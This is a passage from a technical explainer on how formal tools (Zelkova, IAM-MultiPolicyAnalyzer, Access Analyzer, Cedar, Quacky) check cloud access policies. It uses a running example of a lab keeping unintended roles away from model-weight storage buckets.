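- evals: allow EvalRunner to read

The identity policies of Trainer and EvalRunner allow exactly what the owner intends. Notebook and Backup each have an identity policy that allows them to read everything, perhaps because somebody once got tired of access errors. There are no boundaries, session policies, guardrails or encryption keys yet. Of the 24 possible requests, the engine allows ten:

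| Role | weights | corpus | evals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | read, write | read | none |
| EvalRunner | read | none | read |
| Notebook | read (unintended) | read | none |
| Backup | read (unintended) | read (unintended) | read (unintended) |

All six intended requests succeed, but so do four unintended ones. Notebook can read the weights because the bucket policy delegates access to account 111 and Notebook's identity policy allows the read. Backup can read all three buckets because it is in the same account as the buckets, so its identity policy is enough.

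Notebook and Backup have identical identity policies, and the evals bucket policy mentions neither of them, yet the engine denies Notebook access to evals but allows Backup. The only difference is the account each belongs to. If the company moved Backup to account 111 without changing any policy, Backup would lose access to evals and keep its access to weights and corpus.

Naming Trainer and EvalRunner in the weights bucket's policy instead of account 111 would shut out Notebook. It would not affect Backup, which doesn't need the bucket policy's permission.

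### Why separate answers cannot be joined

Zelkova, which turns one policy into one formula, could check each of these policies, but joining the results with "and" or "or" fails. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows why with three cases. In each case, a role called Ace in account 111 tries to read a bucket called Photo in account 222.

| Case | Ace's identity policy | Photo's bucket policy | Zelkova's answer for each policy | Engine's decision |
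|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | allows account 111 | no, no | denied |
| B | allows the read | none | yes, no | denied |
| C | allows the read | allows account 111 | yes, no | allowed |

In case C, Zelkova returns "no" for the bucket policy alone because the policy allows the principal 111, but the request comes from 111/Ace. The engine still allows the request because account 111 has delegated its access to Ace.

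Cases B and C have the same pair of answers but opposite decisions, so no rule that looks only at the two answers can get both cases right. The cases differ in whether the bucket policy delegates to Ace's account, and reducing that policy's result to a plain "no" discards this information.

In the running example, ten requests are allowed. Requiring both policies to allow a request finds only two of them, Trainer writing weights and EvalRunner reading evals, and misses all four unintended ones. Requiring only one policy to allow a request gives eleven, because this wrongly adds Notebook reading evals. If an analyst treats "account 111" as every role in that account, requiring both gives seven and misses Backup entirely, while requiring only one gives twelve.

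The "or" rule also gives the wrong result when one policy explicitly denies a request. Barnett and colleagues describe a bucket policy that allows a role in the bucket's own account, while the role's identity policy explicitly denies the request. The rule would let the role in because one of the two policies allows it, but the engine denies access. A policy can fail to allow a request because it contains nothing relevant or because it forbids the request. The engine treats these cases differently, but a yes-or-no answer for each policy does not record which case applies.

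### Reading the bucket policy twice

Barnett and colleagues, who all work at AWS, built a tool called IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer that keeps the missing information. It still uses Zelkova for each policy, but it evaluates the bucket policy a second time with the account in place of the role. For Notebook's request to read the weights, the evaluations are:

```
identity   =  Notebook's policy allows (Notebook, read, weights)    true
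direct     =  bucket policy allows (Notebook, read, weights)        false
delegated  =  bucket policy allows (account 111, read, weights)     true

allowed    =  identity  ∧  (direct ∨ delegated)                     true
```

A matching deny in any of the three evaluations rejects the request before the formula applies, even if the deny names the account and not the role. The formula gives the engine's decision in each of the cases with Ace. Case A fails because identity is false, and case B fails because direct and delegated are both false.

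The tool can start from a particular role or leave the principal for the solver to find. If the solver has to find the principal, all three evaluations must use the same request. For example, if the solver tries Notebook in the identity policy, it must use Notebook's own account in the second reading of the bucket policy, so that it cannot combine one role's permissions with those of another role's account. The tool therefore also includes rules about the type of principal and how AWS writes its name, because users, roles and sessions each receive delegated access by a different path. A session, for example, gets its access through the role, which may get it through the account.

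Barnett and colleagues wrote this logic in a small language of their own. The engine makes about a billion decisions a second, and its programmers wrote it for speed, so a direct translation of its code would have produced formulas that neither people nor solvers could handle well. AWS's public documentation describes the rules too loosely to compare with the code line by line. The small language follows the order of the engine's steps, so a programmer can compare the two side by side, and Zelkova handles the details of each policy.

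### Testing the model against the engine

A model of the engine is useful only if it makes the same decisions. Barnett and colleagues tested their model on about 1,500 cases, each a set of policies and a request. They ran each case through the model, the engine itself, and a program they wrote by following AWS's documentation as literally as they could.

The test cases covered the possible combinations of policy types and results, where each policy could allow the request, explicitly deny it or do neither. They did not vary how a single policy reaches its result, such as whether it allows a read by an exact name, a wildcard or a network range. The reason given was that years of use had already tested Zelkova on single policies.

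The model and the engine gave the same result in every case. The program based on the documentation gave different results in two, and AWS has since changed its documentation. One gap involved NotPrincipal, a policy element that applies a statement to everyone except the principals it lists. The documentation had not fully described how NotPrincipal in a resource policy works for a role with a permissions boundary. AWS now warns customers not to use it to deny access where such roles are involved. It suggests a deny statement that covers everyone, with a condition that exempts the chosen principal.

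The tests are good evidence of how the layers combine because they cover the combinations systematically. They are not a proof, and nobody outside AWS can repeat them because the engine's code is not public. Only two gaps appeared in 1,500 cases, but a similar tool built from the documentation alone would have had both errors, and its developer would have had no engine code to check it against.

### Finding everyone who can reach sensitive data

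Amazon, like Stedi, uses its tool to guard customer data. Some of this data, such as payment and health records, is highly sensitive, and only a few applications should be able to read it. An internal security tool regularly runs IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer to list every principal that can access this data. The analysis takes into account the principals' identity policies, the resource policies on the data and the policies set for the organisation. Somebody can then compare the list with the principals that should have access.

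The security tool predates IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, and its developers had built their own method of merging several policies into one question for Zelkova, with shortcuts to make it faster. When Barnett and colleagues ran both methods on 3,819 of the tool's requests, the answers always matched, and the new method took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. So a careful team can combine policies by hand and get the right answers, at least for the identity policies and service control policies in that comparison. The developers still switched to the new method, because its model had been tested against the engine and it also let them include resource policies.

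Another team at Amazon uses the model before changing a service control policy. One such change can affect every principal in a large part of the company, so the team checks that the new version doesn't allow forbidden access or block access that applications need. The second check would also be valuable to a laboratory, because staff would likely soon switch off a guardrail that protected the weights but stopped a training run.

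In a random sample of one million requests, the tool had a median time of 182 milliseconds and answered 99% within 349 milliseconds. At that speed, a daily check of a few buckets against every role in a company would take very little time.

Amazon uses the tool regularly and not as a trial, but Barnett and colleagues give two figures for its use that do not obviously agree. One is hundreds of thousands to over a million uses in a single day, and the other is about two million requests a week, or roughly 286,000 a day. Both can be right only if most days are near the bottom of the daily range, or if the two figures count different things.

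### Closing the gaps with a key and a guardrail

The owner in the example could remove all four unintended permissions by correcting the identity policies of Notebook and Backup. That is worth doing, but the weights would then be safe only as long as nobody wrote another careless identity policy in either account. Extra layers of policy protect against later mistakes too.

An encryption key is one such layer. If a bucket's files are encrypted with a key from AWS's Key Management Service, a role needs permission to use the key as well as to read the files. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot Access Denied errors* lists a missing key permission among the reasons a user from another account cannot read a bucket whose policy gives that account full access.

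AWS controls access to keys more strictly than access to buckets. An identity policy alone can grant access to a bucket in the same account, but it can grant access to a key only if the key policy allows this. Even the account's root user, who starts with full access to most things, has no access to a key unless a policy grants it.

The default key policy removes much of this strictness. It contains a statement that names the key's own account, and AWS explains that this lets the account grant access to the key through identity policies. If the owner keeps that statement, Backup can decrypt the weights as soon as its identity policy allows it to use the key, and a policy written to let it "read everything" may well allow that. The owner therefore has to replace the default with a policy that lets only Trainer and EvalRunner use the key, and lets an administrator manage it but not decrypt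 with it. According to AWS's *Allowing users in other accounts to use a KMS key* (2026), roles in another account also need permission in their own identity policies, so Trainer and EvalRunner need it there too.

With this key on the weights bucket, two unintended permissions remain. Backup can still read corpus and evals, which the key does not protect.

The owner could instead add a guardrail, such as a resource control policy on account 222 that denies any principal outside account 111 read and write access to the three buckets. This would block Backup from all three, because a deny in a guardrail overrides Backup's identity policy. It wouldn't affect Notebook, which is in account 111, so one unintended permission would remain.

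| Unintended request | With the key policy only | With the guardrail only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook reads weights | denied | allowed | denied |
| Backup reads weights | denied | denied | denied |
| Backup reads corpus | allowed | denied | denied |
| Backup reads evals | allowed | denied | denied |
| Number left | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With both layers in place, the engine allows exactly the six intended requests. Other combinations would also work. For example, separate keys for corpus and evals, each open only to the intended roles, would make the guardrail unnecessary.

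The zero in the table applies only to the four existing roles. If an administrator in account 111 creates a fifth role with permission to read everything, that role cannot read the weights, because the key policy does not allow it. It also cannot read evals, because that bucket policy names only EvalRunner. But it can read corpus, because the corpus bucket still delegates access to the whole of account 111 and the guardrail allows that account.

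A check of this arrangement also has to include permissions that are easy to overlook. Grants in the key service are separate permissions to use a key and do not appear in its key policy. A key that the company shares through AWS's Resource Access Manager has a second key policy, which Resource Access Manager writes and manages, and AWS evaluates the two together. Some AWS services also act through their own service-linked roles. According to an answer in *Do any permission policy types apply to service-linked roles*, a thread on AWS's question forum, resource control policies do not restrict these roles. A forum answer is a weak source, but the claim is worth checking before relying on the guardrail. If it were true and Backup were such a role, the guardrail would not stop Backup from reading corpus and evals.

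### Grants inherited from folders

Each layer described so far applies to one role, one resource or one account. Many systems also arrange resources in folders and people in groups, so a grant at the top applies to everything beneath it.

Google Cloud works this way. A company's resources form a tree, with the organisation at the top, then folders, then projects, then single resources such as buckets. Gouglidis, Kagia and Hu (2023), in *Model Checking Access Control Policies*, wrote a formal definition of the system from Google's public documentation. In their definition, a policy is a list of grants, and each resource inherits the grants of everything above it:

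```
grants on a bucket  =  the bucket's own  ∪  its project's
                       ∪  its folders'  ∪  the organisation's
```

The symbol ∪ means the union of the sets. A lower-level policy can add grants but cannot remove inherited ones. If the invented company kept its three buckets in one Google Cloud folder and gave Notebook read access to the folder so that researchers could load the corpus, Notebook could also read weights and evals. The policy on the weights bucket itself would not list this access.

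Moving a resource also changes who can reach it. A bucket moved to another folder loses the grants it inherited from the old folder and inherits those of the new one. Someone reorganizing folders can therefore give a whole department access to a bucket without editing a policy.

Gouglidis and colleagues tested their definition with NuSMV, a model checker, which is a program that searches every state of a finite model for one that breaks a stated property. In one of their three examples, a project contains a bucket for uploaded files. The project's policy lets alice, a data expert, create and delete files, and lets a group of three uploaders create them. The bucket has no policy of its own.

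To put this into the NuSMV model checker, they copied each of the project's grants down to the bucket and replaced the group with a list of its members. They then wrote properties for NuSMV to check. It rejected one under which the uploaders could delete files, because no grant gives them that permission. It also rejected one under which nobody except alice could create files, because the three uploaders inherit that permission through their group and the project.

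The examples show that the method can follow inheritance correctly, but not that it finds mistakes in real policies. All three came from Google's website, each had only two policies, and the answers were easy to work out by hand. The researchers defined the system using pages that date from 2019 and 2020 or earlier, and they report no comparison with the decisions that Google's engine makes. The model also lists group members by name, so when somebody joins the group, it is out of date until someone adds the new name.

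### Groups inside groups

Some systems let a policy name a group of users, and groups can contain other groups. A policy that admits "research staff" may then let in a contractor who belongs to a subgroup of a subgroup. AWS bucket policies avoid this problem because they cannot name groups. AWS uses groups only to give identity policies to their members.

Cedar, an open-source language in which developers write access policies for their own applications, supports this directly. A Cedar policy can permit a request if the principal is in a certain group, or if the resource is in a certain folder, at any depth. The engine can look this up in its record of group and folder membership. A solver that analyses the policy in advance has no such record, so it should ideally cover every possible arrangement of groups.

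Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, describes how Cedar's analysis does this. It represents membership as a function, called `ancestors` here, which gives the set of all groups that contain a principal or group, directly or through other groups. The solver may choose any values for this function, with two restrictions:

```
x ∉ ancestors(x)

y ∈ ancestors(x)  ⇒  ancestors(y) ⊆ ancestors(x)
```

The symbol ∈ means "is in", ∉ means "is not in", and ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand one. The first restriction rules out cycles, so no group can contain itself, even through other groups. The second makes membership transitive, so if x is in y, then x is also in every group that contains y.

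Without the second restriction, the solver could report violations that can't happen. Suppose Notebook is in a group called tools, and tools is in a group called interactive. One policy permits members of tools to read the weights, and another forbids members of interactive from reading them. In Cedar, as in AWS, a forbid overrides a permit, so the engine will deny Notebook access. But a solver that isn't required to treat membership as transitive could put Notebook in tools and tools in interactive while leaving Notebook out of interactive. It would wrongly report that Notebook can read the weights.

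Both restrictions should hold for every principal, group and folder that could exist. Formulas that quantify over all of these tend to make solvers time out or return "unknown". Cedar's analysis therefore imposes the restrictions only on the finite set of entities that the policies can reach, such as the principal in the request and the groups named in the policies. In the example above, these entities are Notebook, tools and interactive.

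The solver can still return impossible ancestor relationships for entities that the policies can't reach. In Torlak's example of an invented online learning platform, one policy lets all users take introductory computer science courses. The solver found a request that the policy allows, but its answer also made a category called "All" its own ancestor, which nothing ruled out because the policy never mentions "All". The analysis repairs such a result before showing it to anyone. It keeps the solver's choices for the entities that the policies can reach and gives every other entity an empty set of ancestors. Torlak has proved that this repair doesn't change the policies' decision, and the owner gets a counterexample with an arrangement of groups that could really exist.

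## How to state which principals are unintended

A solver can list the ten requests that the invented company's policies allow, but nothing in the policies marks four of them as mistakes. Notebook's permission to read the weights looks just like EvalRunner's. Only the owner's table of intended access distinguishes them, and someone has to translate that table into logic before a solver can use it.

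The owner can state which principals are unintended in several ways, which take different amounts of work. They can write a list of acceptable access, or rely on the cloud provider's definition of a dangerous policy, the previous version of the policy, or a log of past requests.

### Writing the intention as a policy

The owner's table can serve as a reference policy, the ceiling that the real policy must not exceed. For the weights bucket, it becomes:

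- allow Trainer to read and write weights
- allow EvalRunner to read weights

The bucket policy from the example fails this check. It allows account 111 to read, but the reference policy does not list that account, so the solver returns a request with account 111 as the principal. If the owner replaces the account with the names of the two roles, the policy passes.

But an empty bucket policy would pass too, and it would stop all training. To catch that mistake, the owner needs a second reference policy that states the least access the company's jobs require. The owner then checks that the real policy allows all of that access. In the example, both reference policies would be the same because the owner wants exactly the access in the table. In a real company they would usually differ, since some access is acceptable but not necessary.

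Neither check on the bucket policy would find Backup, because it reads the weights through its own identity policy. The owner also has to check the identity policies, or compare the reference policy with the engine's combined decision.

AWS sells checks of this kind for single policies. A customer can supply either a reference policy or a list of actions and resources that a policy must not grant (AWS, *Checks for validating policies*). The list is quicker to write. If the owner puts reading the weights on the list, the check will reject the "read everything" policies of Notebook and Backup. It will also reject the policies of Trainer and EvalRunner, because the list can't include exceptions. Somebody therefore has to remember which roles to exempt.

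A failed check identifies the statements that caused it one at a time. This shows the policy's author where to edit, but not which request the policy would allow. If the analysis can't determine whether a statement grants the access, the policy fails the check, so a harmless policy may occasionally need manual review.

These checks use only the text of the policies. Suppose the reference policy allows any account in the company's organisation to read a file, and the real policy allows account 111 to read it. The owner knows that account 111 belongs to the organisation, so the real policy is acceptable. The check cannot confirm this because it has no list of the organisation's accounts, and AWS warns that the check cannot make comparisons that depend on a requester's account or organisation.

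### Stedi's check on its own staff

Stedi, the software company that wants to prove its staff can't reach customer data, wrote its intention as a policy too. Call it Q, a policy that allows reading and writing every file. For each role, with its identity policies combined into X, the solver runs two checks:

```
Q ∧ ¬X   unsatisfiable:  the role can do everything in Q
Q ∧ X    unsatisfiable:  the role can do nothing in Q
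```

Stedi labels the role "allowed" if only the first formula is unsatisfiable, and "prohibited" if only the second is. Any other role is "inconclusive", and somebody has to investigate it.

In one test, Jeon and colleagues expected three allowed roles and no inconclusive ones. They found one inconclusive role, which could read every file but could not write any. They considered this result correct because the evidence did not settle the matter. But a role that can read every file already violates confidentiality. The result was inconclusive only because Q combined reading with writing. Separate checks would have returned "allowed" for reading and "prohibited" for writing.

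For the weights bucket, the answer to the same question would be "allowed" for Trainer and "inconclusive" for the other three roles. This is a poor answer because the owner wants EvalRunner to read the weights but wants to shut out Notebook and Backup.

Stedi's result also covers less than the company promised its customers. In 2023 the tool handled neither conditions nor resource policies, so it would have missed a bucket policy that gave a staff role access. But Stedi copied its organisation-level policies into each customer's account, so the tool only had to examine the roles there. The check is fast enough to run often, with a median time of 58 milliseconds on 1,000 randomly generated policies, although the slowest took more than 12 seconds.

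### Comparing an edit with the previous version

An owner who has no reference policy can use the existing policy as one. AWS supports this with CheckNoNewAccess, described in *IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*. The check fails if the edited policy allows any request that the existing policy does not.

This check works well if somebody has already reviewed the old policy carefully. If an engineer gives Notebook write access to the weights while fixing something else, the check will catch it. But it accepts every mistake in the old version. Notebook and Backup can already read everything, so an edit that leaves that permission in place can pass. Somebody could even narrow Notebook's policy from "read everything" to "read weights", and the check would find no new access, although the edit keeps Notebook's worst permission and removes the one it needs.

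The baseline also changes over time. If a reviewer wrongly approves a new grant on Monday, that grant is part of the old version on Tuesday, so later checks won't flag it, whereas checks against a fixed reference policy would.

Some changes widen access without editing any grant. For example, removing Notebook's permissions boundary may give it access to more buckets, but comparing its identity policy before and after the removal will show no difference.

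### A built-in definition of public access

Almost nobody wants the whole internet to read a private bucket, so a cloud provider can check for public access without asking the owner anything. AWS's Block Public Access setting does this, which requires an exact definition of "public". According to D'Antoni and colleagues, the definition had to match customers' understanding of the word, be precise enough for a solver, and require no information from the customer.

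AWS expects a policy to name a limited number of trusted entities, such as accounts, networks or users, and considers the policy public if it allows access by anyone else. For example, a grant to any account is public, unlike a grant to account 111 only.

Network addresses don't fit this rule well. One company may own a /8 block, which contains 16,777,216 addresses, and may reasonably want to admit all of them. But a policy could list hundreds of such blocks and admit the entire internet without using a wildcard. After talking to customers, AWS decided to treat a policy as public if it admits more addresses than one /8 block contains.

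To count the addresses, Zelkova sorts them into groups that the policy treats alike. D'Antoni and colleagues give an example in which a policy allows access by a user named Alice from 14.0.0.0/7 and by a user named Bob from 20.0.0.0/7, but denies everyone in 14.0.0.0/8. User names don't count as trusted because AWS does not assign them, so the addresses matter:

| Addresses | How many | Does the policy allow any request? |
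|---|---|---|
| 14.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | no, because of the deny |
| 15.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | yes, from Alice |
| 20.0.0.0/7 | 33,554,432 | yes, from Bob |

The solver only has to test one address from each group. It then adds up the sizes of the groups that the policy allows. The total here is 50,331,648, three times the limit, so the policy is public.

One of Zelkova's solvers cannot do arithmetic, so a second version of the method works out beforehand which combinations of groups would exceed the limit. In the example, the third group exceeds it alone, and the first two exceed it together. The formula then only has to express whether the policy allows every group in one of those combinations. On 700,000 policies containing IP addresses, this version missed the three-second time limit seven times, and the version with arithmetic missed it 13 times.

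The limit suits a setting that has to work for millions of customers, but it is far too loose for model weights. A policy that lets anyone at 16 million addresses read the weights would pass. If those addresses belonged to a company that rents out servers, an attacker could rent one and read the weights. An owner who wants to allow access only from an office network of 256 addresses should put that range in a reference policy.

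A check for public access also misses all four unintended permissions in the example, because Notebook and Backup both belong to the company.

### Why Amazon stopped asking for specifications

Amazon concluded that most of its customers would never write a specification. Defining acceptable access takes a lot of work, and the customer gets back only a yes or a no, which doesn't show whether the definition was right. According to *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, the user must be able to work out which properties matter, express them formally and interpret the result.

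IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS released in December 2019, reports who has access under a policy instead of checking whether the policy is correct. It produces a short list of findings, each describing some access that the policy allows. The owner decides whether each finding is intended, archives those that are, and edits the policy to remove the access described in the others.

Amazon credits this approach with much of Zelkova's growth, from about a thousand solver calls a day to a billion within five years. This growth is good evidence that customers will turn on a tool that doesn't require a specification, but much weaker evidence that they review the findings well, because many of the calls are automatic. Access Analyzer rechecks policies whenever somebody changes them, and at regular intervals in case it missed a change.

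### How the summary is made

Stratified abstraction summarises a policy by testing groups of requests, starting with the largest and splitting a group only when a smaller one describes the access better. Testing every possible request and listing those the policy allows would be impractical, because AWS account numbers alone have a trillion possible values.

Suppose somebody adds a network restriction to the weights bucket, so that its policy has three statements:

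- allow account 111 to read
- allow Trainer to write
- deny every request from outside lab-net, unless it comes from Trainer

For read requests, the algorithm forms groups from the values that the policy mentions. The principal can be anyone, anyone in account 111, or Trainer, and the network can be any network or lab-net. That gives 3 × 2 = 6 groups.

For each group, the algorithm sets aside the requests that belong to a smaller group and uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows any of the rest. If it does, the algorithm reports the whole group as a finding. Otherwise, it splits the group and tests the smaller groups.

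| Group | Requests left to test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| anyone, any network | outside account 111 and outside lab-net | none allowed: split |
| account 111, any network | account 111 except Trainer, outside lab-net | none allowed: split |
| anyone, lab-net | outside account 111, on lab-net | none allowed: split |
| Trainer, any network | Trainer, outside lab-net | allowed: report |
| account 111, lab-net | account 111 except Trainer, on lab-net | allowed: report |

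The sixth group, Trainer on lab-net, lies inside both findings, so the algorithm skips it. Write requests add one more finding, and the owner sees this summary:

- Trainer can read weights from any network.
- Anyone in account 111 can read weights from lab-net.
- Trainer can write weights from any network.

The findings no longer include the deny rule or its exception, and the owner can judge each finding separately. This is safe because the findings together cover every request the policy allows, so the policy is acceptable if every finding is.

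The second finding shows the weakness of relying on a reviewer. It covers Notebook's access without naming Notebook, so an owner who knows that Trainer and EvalRunner belong to account 111 may well approve it. The summary omits Backup, which can read the weights from lab-net, because Backup's permission comes from an identity policy and the summary covers only the bucket policy.

Findings can also include access that the policy denies. Backes and colleagues accept this to avoid findings with exceptions, which are harder to read. This matters for the original weights policy, which allowed account 111 to read the weights but denied Notebook. The algorithm would find that the policy allows requests from the rest of account 111, and report that account 111 can read the weights. It would report the same thing if somebody deleted the deny. So the owner can't learn from the summary whether Notebook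 has access, but can find out by checking the policy against a reference policy.

Summaries make complicated policies much shorter. Backes and colleagues took 1,387 policies that customers were using and kept the 165 with at least ten possible findings. For 64% of these, the algorithm reported no more than a fifth of the possible findings. It took less than 430 milliseconds per finding for all but one policy.

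### Trusted insiders

Access Analyzer originally looked only for access from outside a "zone of trust", which is an account or organisation that the customer chooses. The tool treats every principal within the zone as trusted, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*. If the owner of the weights chooses account 222, the tool reports the grant to account 111, but it reports nothing if the owner chooses an organisation that contains both accounts. Backup is inside the zone in either case, so this check does not report Backup's access.

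IAM Access Analyzer has produced findings about access from inside the organisation since 17 June 2025 (Patel and Ivanou, *AWS Partners enhance cloud security with new IAM Access Analyzer*). The owner selects important resources, and the tool lists the users and roles that can access them. AWS (2025) says the analysis combines identity policies, resource policies and both kinds of organisation guardrail. The tool should therefore name Notebook and Backup for the weights bucket, which makes the owner's job much easier than a finding about "anyone in account 111" would.

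The tool monitors the selected resources daily, so it may report an unintended permission only after somebody has had time to copy the weights. AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer internal access analyzer* states that the tool produces no internal findings for an organisation with more than 70,000 users and roles, and that the customer must set it up separately in each AWS region. If a company copies its weights to a second region without setting up the tool there, the analysis won't include the copy.

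IAM Access Analyzer also does not report access by service principals, the identities that AWS services use, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*. The tool would list the Backup role in the example because it is an ordinary role, but it would produce no finding if the company let an AWS service read the bucket under the service's own identity.

### Counting what a policy allows

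Comparing two policies shows which is more permissive, but not by how much. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) presents Quacky, a tool that counts the requests a policy allows. Quacky uses a model counter, a program that counts the solutions to a formula instead of finding one.

One of their cases is a mistake by AWS itself. In December 2021 AWS expanded the policy that its automated support systems use, and accidentally included GetObject, the action that reads files from storage buckets. A bot that tracks policy changes published the new version on GitHub, users raised concerns, and AWS removed the action. Quacky gave these counts for simplified versions of the policy, with resource names of up to 100 characters:

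| Version | Actions | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| With GetObject | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| After the fix | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

Eiers and colleagues write that GetObject increased permissiveness by almost an order of magnitude, but by their counts the increase was about 25%. The counts do distinguish GetObject from some of the other actions, since removing DescribeJob instead would have left the total at 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵. But the size of the count is a poor guide to harm, because even without GetObject, the action that caused the alarm, the fixed policy allows about 10⁶⁶ times as many requests as the original.

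The earlier draft that let Notebook read small models has the same problem. Suppose names have at most 20 characters, including the bucket's name, and use only letters, digits and four punctuation marks, as in another of Quacky's examples. The draft allowed Notebook to read about 6.9 × 10²¹ names. Repairing the deny pattern removed 871,266 of them, less than one part in a thousand trillion, so an owner watching the total would see no change. Yet the removed names include weights/t/frontier-7 and every other exposed frontier model within the length limit.

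Counts are more useful when the owner limits them to users and resources that exist. Eiers and colleagues note that a customer can add the known users or resources as a constraint. With the example's four roles, three buckets and two actions, the count is ten requests, but the owner expects six. The difference of four is a clear warning, though the owner still needs the list to know which requests to remove.

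Quacky can also be slow. In their work on IP addresses, D'Antoni and colleagues report that it took more than 100 seconds on average for some simple policies, often with only one statement. That may be acceptable for an occasional audit, but not for a check that runs every time somebody saves a policy.

### Repairing a policy automatically

Tools can help rewrite a policy that its owner has found too permissive. *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (2023) uses counts to do this. The owner supplies a limit on permissiveness and a set of requests that must still succeed, and the method repeatedly tightens the policy.

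Other tools infer which access is intended from past use. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, assume that an application needs only the kinds of access it has used. Their tool, IAM-PolicyRefiner, takes a policy and a log of past requests, for instance from the last 90 days. It looks for the least permissive version of the policy that keeps its structure and still allows every request in the log. The new version can't allow anything the old one didn't.

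In one example, a university instructor lets teaching assistants upload files anywhere in the course's bucket and use its encryption keys from any network address, then holds a practice session. The session's log shows uploads only to the folder for graded work, so the tool limits uploads to that folder, and the assistants can no longer overwrite students' submissions. The key requests came from three addresses that share their first 16 bits. The tool allows every address that starts with those bits, rather than only those three, because an assistant may have a slightly different address next week.

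In tests on real AWS roles, the tool took less than a minute per role and removed up to 99% of the permitted actions. The new policies also allowed all the requests that D'Antoni and colleagues had held back from the log, which suggests that the tool had not overfitted to the requests it was given. But a job that runs once a year may not appear in a 90-day log, and the job could then lose access when somebody needs it, such as to restore a damaged bucket.

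A more serious problem for the weights is that a principal may regularly use access it was never meant to have. If Notebook has only ever read the corpus, the tool can remove its access to the weights. But if Backup has copied the weights every night, the log contains those reads, and any policy the tool produces has to allow them. The method is therefore best at removing unused permissions, and it keeps an unintended one that a job uses every day. D'Antoni and colleagues assume that the log contains no malicious requests, but that doesn't help here, because Backup's copying isn't malicious. It happens because nobody set Backup up to skip the weights.

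The same paper describes an extension that works in the other direction, finding the most permissive version of the policy that rejects every request on a list of undesired ones. An owner could put Backup's reads on that list, but only after deciding that they were unintended. *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with RESTRICTER* (2026) presents a tool that uses a log of allowed and denied requests to tighten each permit rule.

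### Intentions that requests cannot express

Some intentions depend on facts that requests don't contain, such as a person's nationality. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the directive.

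The rule takes one sentence to write, but applying it requires knowing each user's nationality. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Anthropic suspended access worldwide because it could not screen its users by nationality. The government later let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. This exception was probably easier to apply, because a company usually knows which organisations its customers are. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

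The order concerned the use of the models, and the public accounts don't describe Anthropic's storage policies. But the owner of the weights bucket would face the same difficulty with a similar rule. The requests in the example have no nationality attribute. The owner could add one of these conditions to the statements that allow reading:

```
strict:    nationalityExists  ∧  nationality = "US"
if-exists: nationalityExists  ⇒  nationality = "US"
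```

As long as no request has the attribute, the strict condition shuts out everyone, including Trainer, while the if-exists condition has no effect at all. Now suppose the owner uses a solver to look for a foreign national who can read the weights:

```
allowed  ∧  nationalityExists  ∧  nationality ≠ "US"
```

The formula is unsatisfiable with either condition, so both policies pass. For the if-exists version this result is worthless, because foreign nationals can get in with requests that leave out the attribute. The owner also has to check whether the policy allows any request without it:

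```
allowed  ∧  ¬nationalityExists
```

This formula is satisfiable for the if-exists version, which exposes the fault. The strict version passes both checks but is useful only if somebody supplies the missing attribute.

The owner could do that by tagging each role with a nationality, but several people may share Notebook, and Trainer is a program. Trainer's tag could reflect the person who started the job or everyone who can edit its code, and these people may have different nationalities. National Law Review raises a similar point about the June order, which could also cover foreign nationals who reach a model indirectly through a company's internal tools or AI agents. A solver can use whatever tag the request carries, but somebody must decide whose nationality the tag records and make sure it is correct.

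## What a clean result proves, and what it assumes

When a solver finds no request that breaks a property, it has proved that the property holds for a formula meant to represent the policies. The proof extends to the storage bucket that holds the weights only if the formula matches the policies and only the policies can grant access. If either condition fails, the check can pass even though Notebook can read the weights.

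An analysis is sound if the modelled system has no violations whenever the analysis reports none, so an unsound analysis can give false reassurance. It is complete if the modelled system allows every violation the analysis reports, so an incomplete analysis can raise false alarms.

### How one shortcut causes both errors

Suppose a tool skips the regular expression that Zelkova uses for the pattern weights/\*/run-\*/step-\* and ignores the order of the parts. The tool then wrongly treats weights/old/step-3/run-2 as a match. The effect depends on where the pattern appears:

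| Notebook's policy | Can Notebook read the file? | The tool's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| allow weights/\*/run-\*/step-\* | no | yes | false alarm |
| allow weights/\*, deny weights/\*/run-\*/step-\* | yes | no | false reassurance |

In the allow statement, the shortcut makes the policy look more permissive than it is, so the owner investigates a leak that doesn't exist. In the deny statement, it makes the policy look stricter than it is, and the owner never learns that Notebook can read the file.

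A verification tool can approximate policy rules and remain sound if the approximation never leaves out a request that the policy allows. An approximate allow rule must therefore cover every request the real rule covers, and an approximate deny rule must cover only requests the real rule covers. When a tool compares two policies by searching for requests that X allows and Y does not (X ∧ ¬Y), these requirements reverse for the reference policy Y, because the search would miss any request that Y only appears to allow.

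Either property is easy to get alone. A program that rejects every policy is sound, and one that passes every policy is complete, but neither is useful. For model weights, soundness matters more, because false alarms are easier to detect than missed violations. An engineer can test a reported violation by sending the same request to the authorization engine, and if the engine refuses it, the alarm was false. After a clean result, the engineer has no such request to test. False alarms still do harm, because staff who see many of them stop reading them.

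### A search with a size limit

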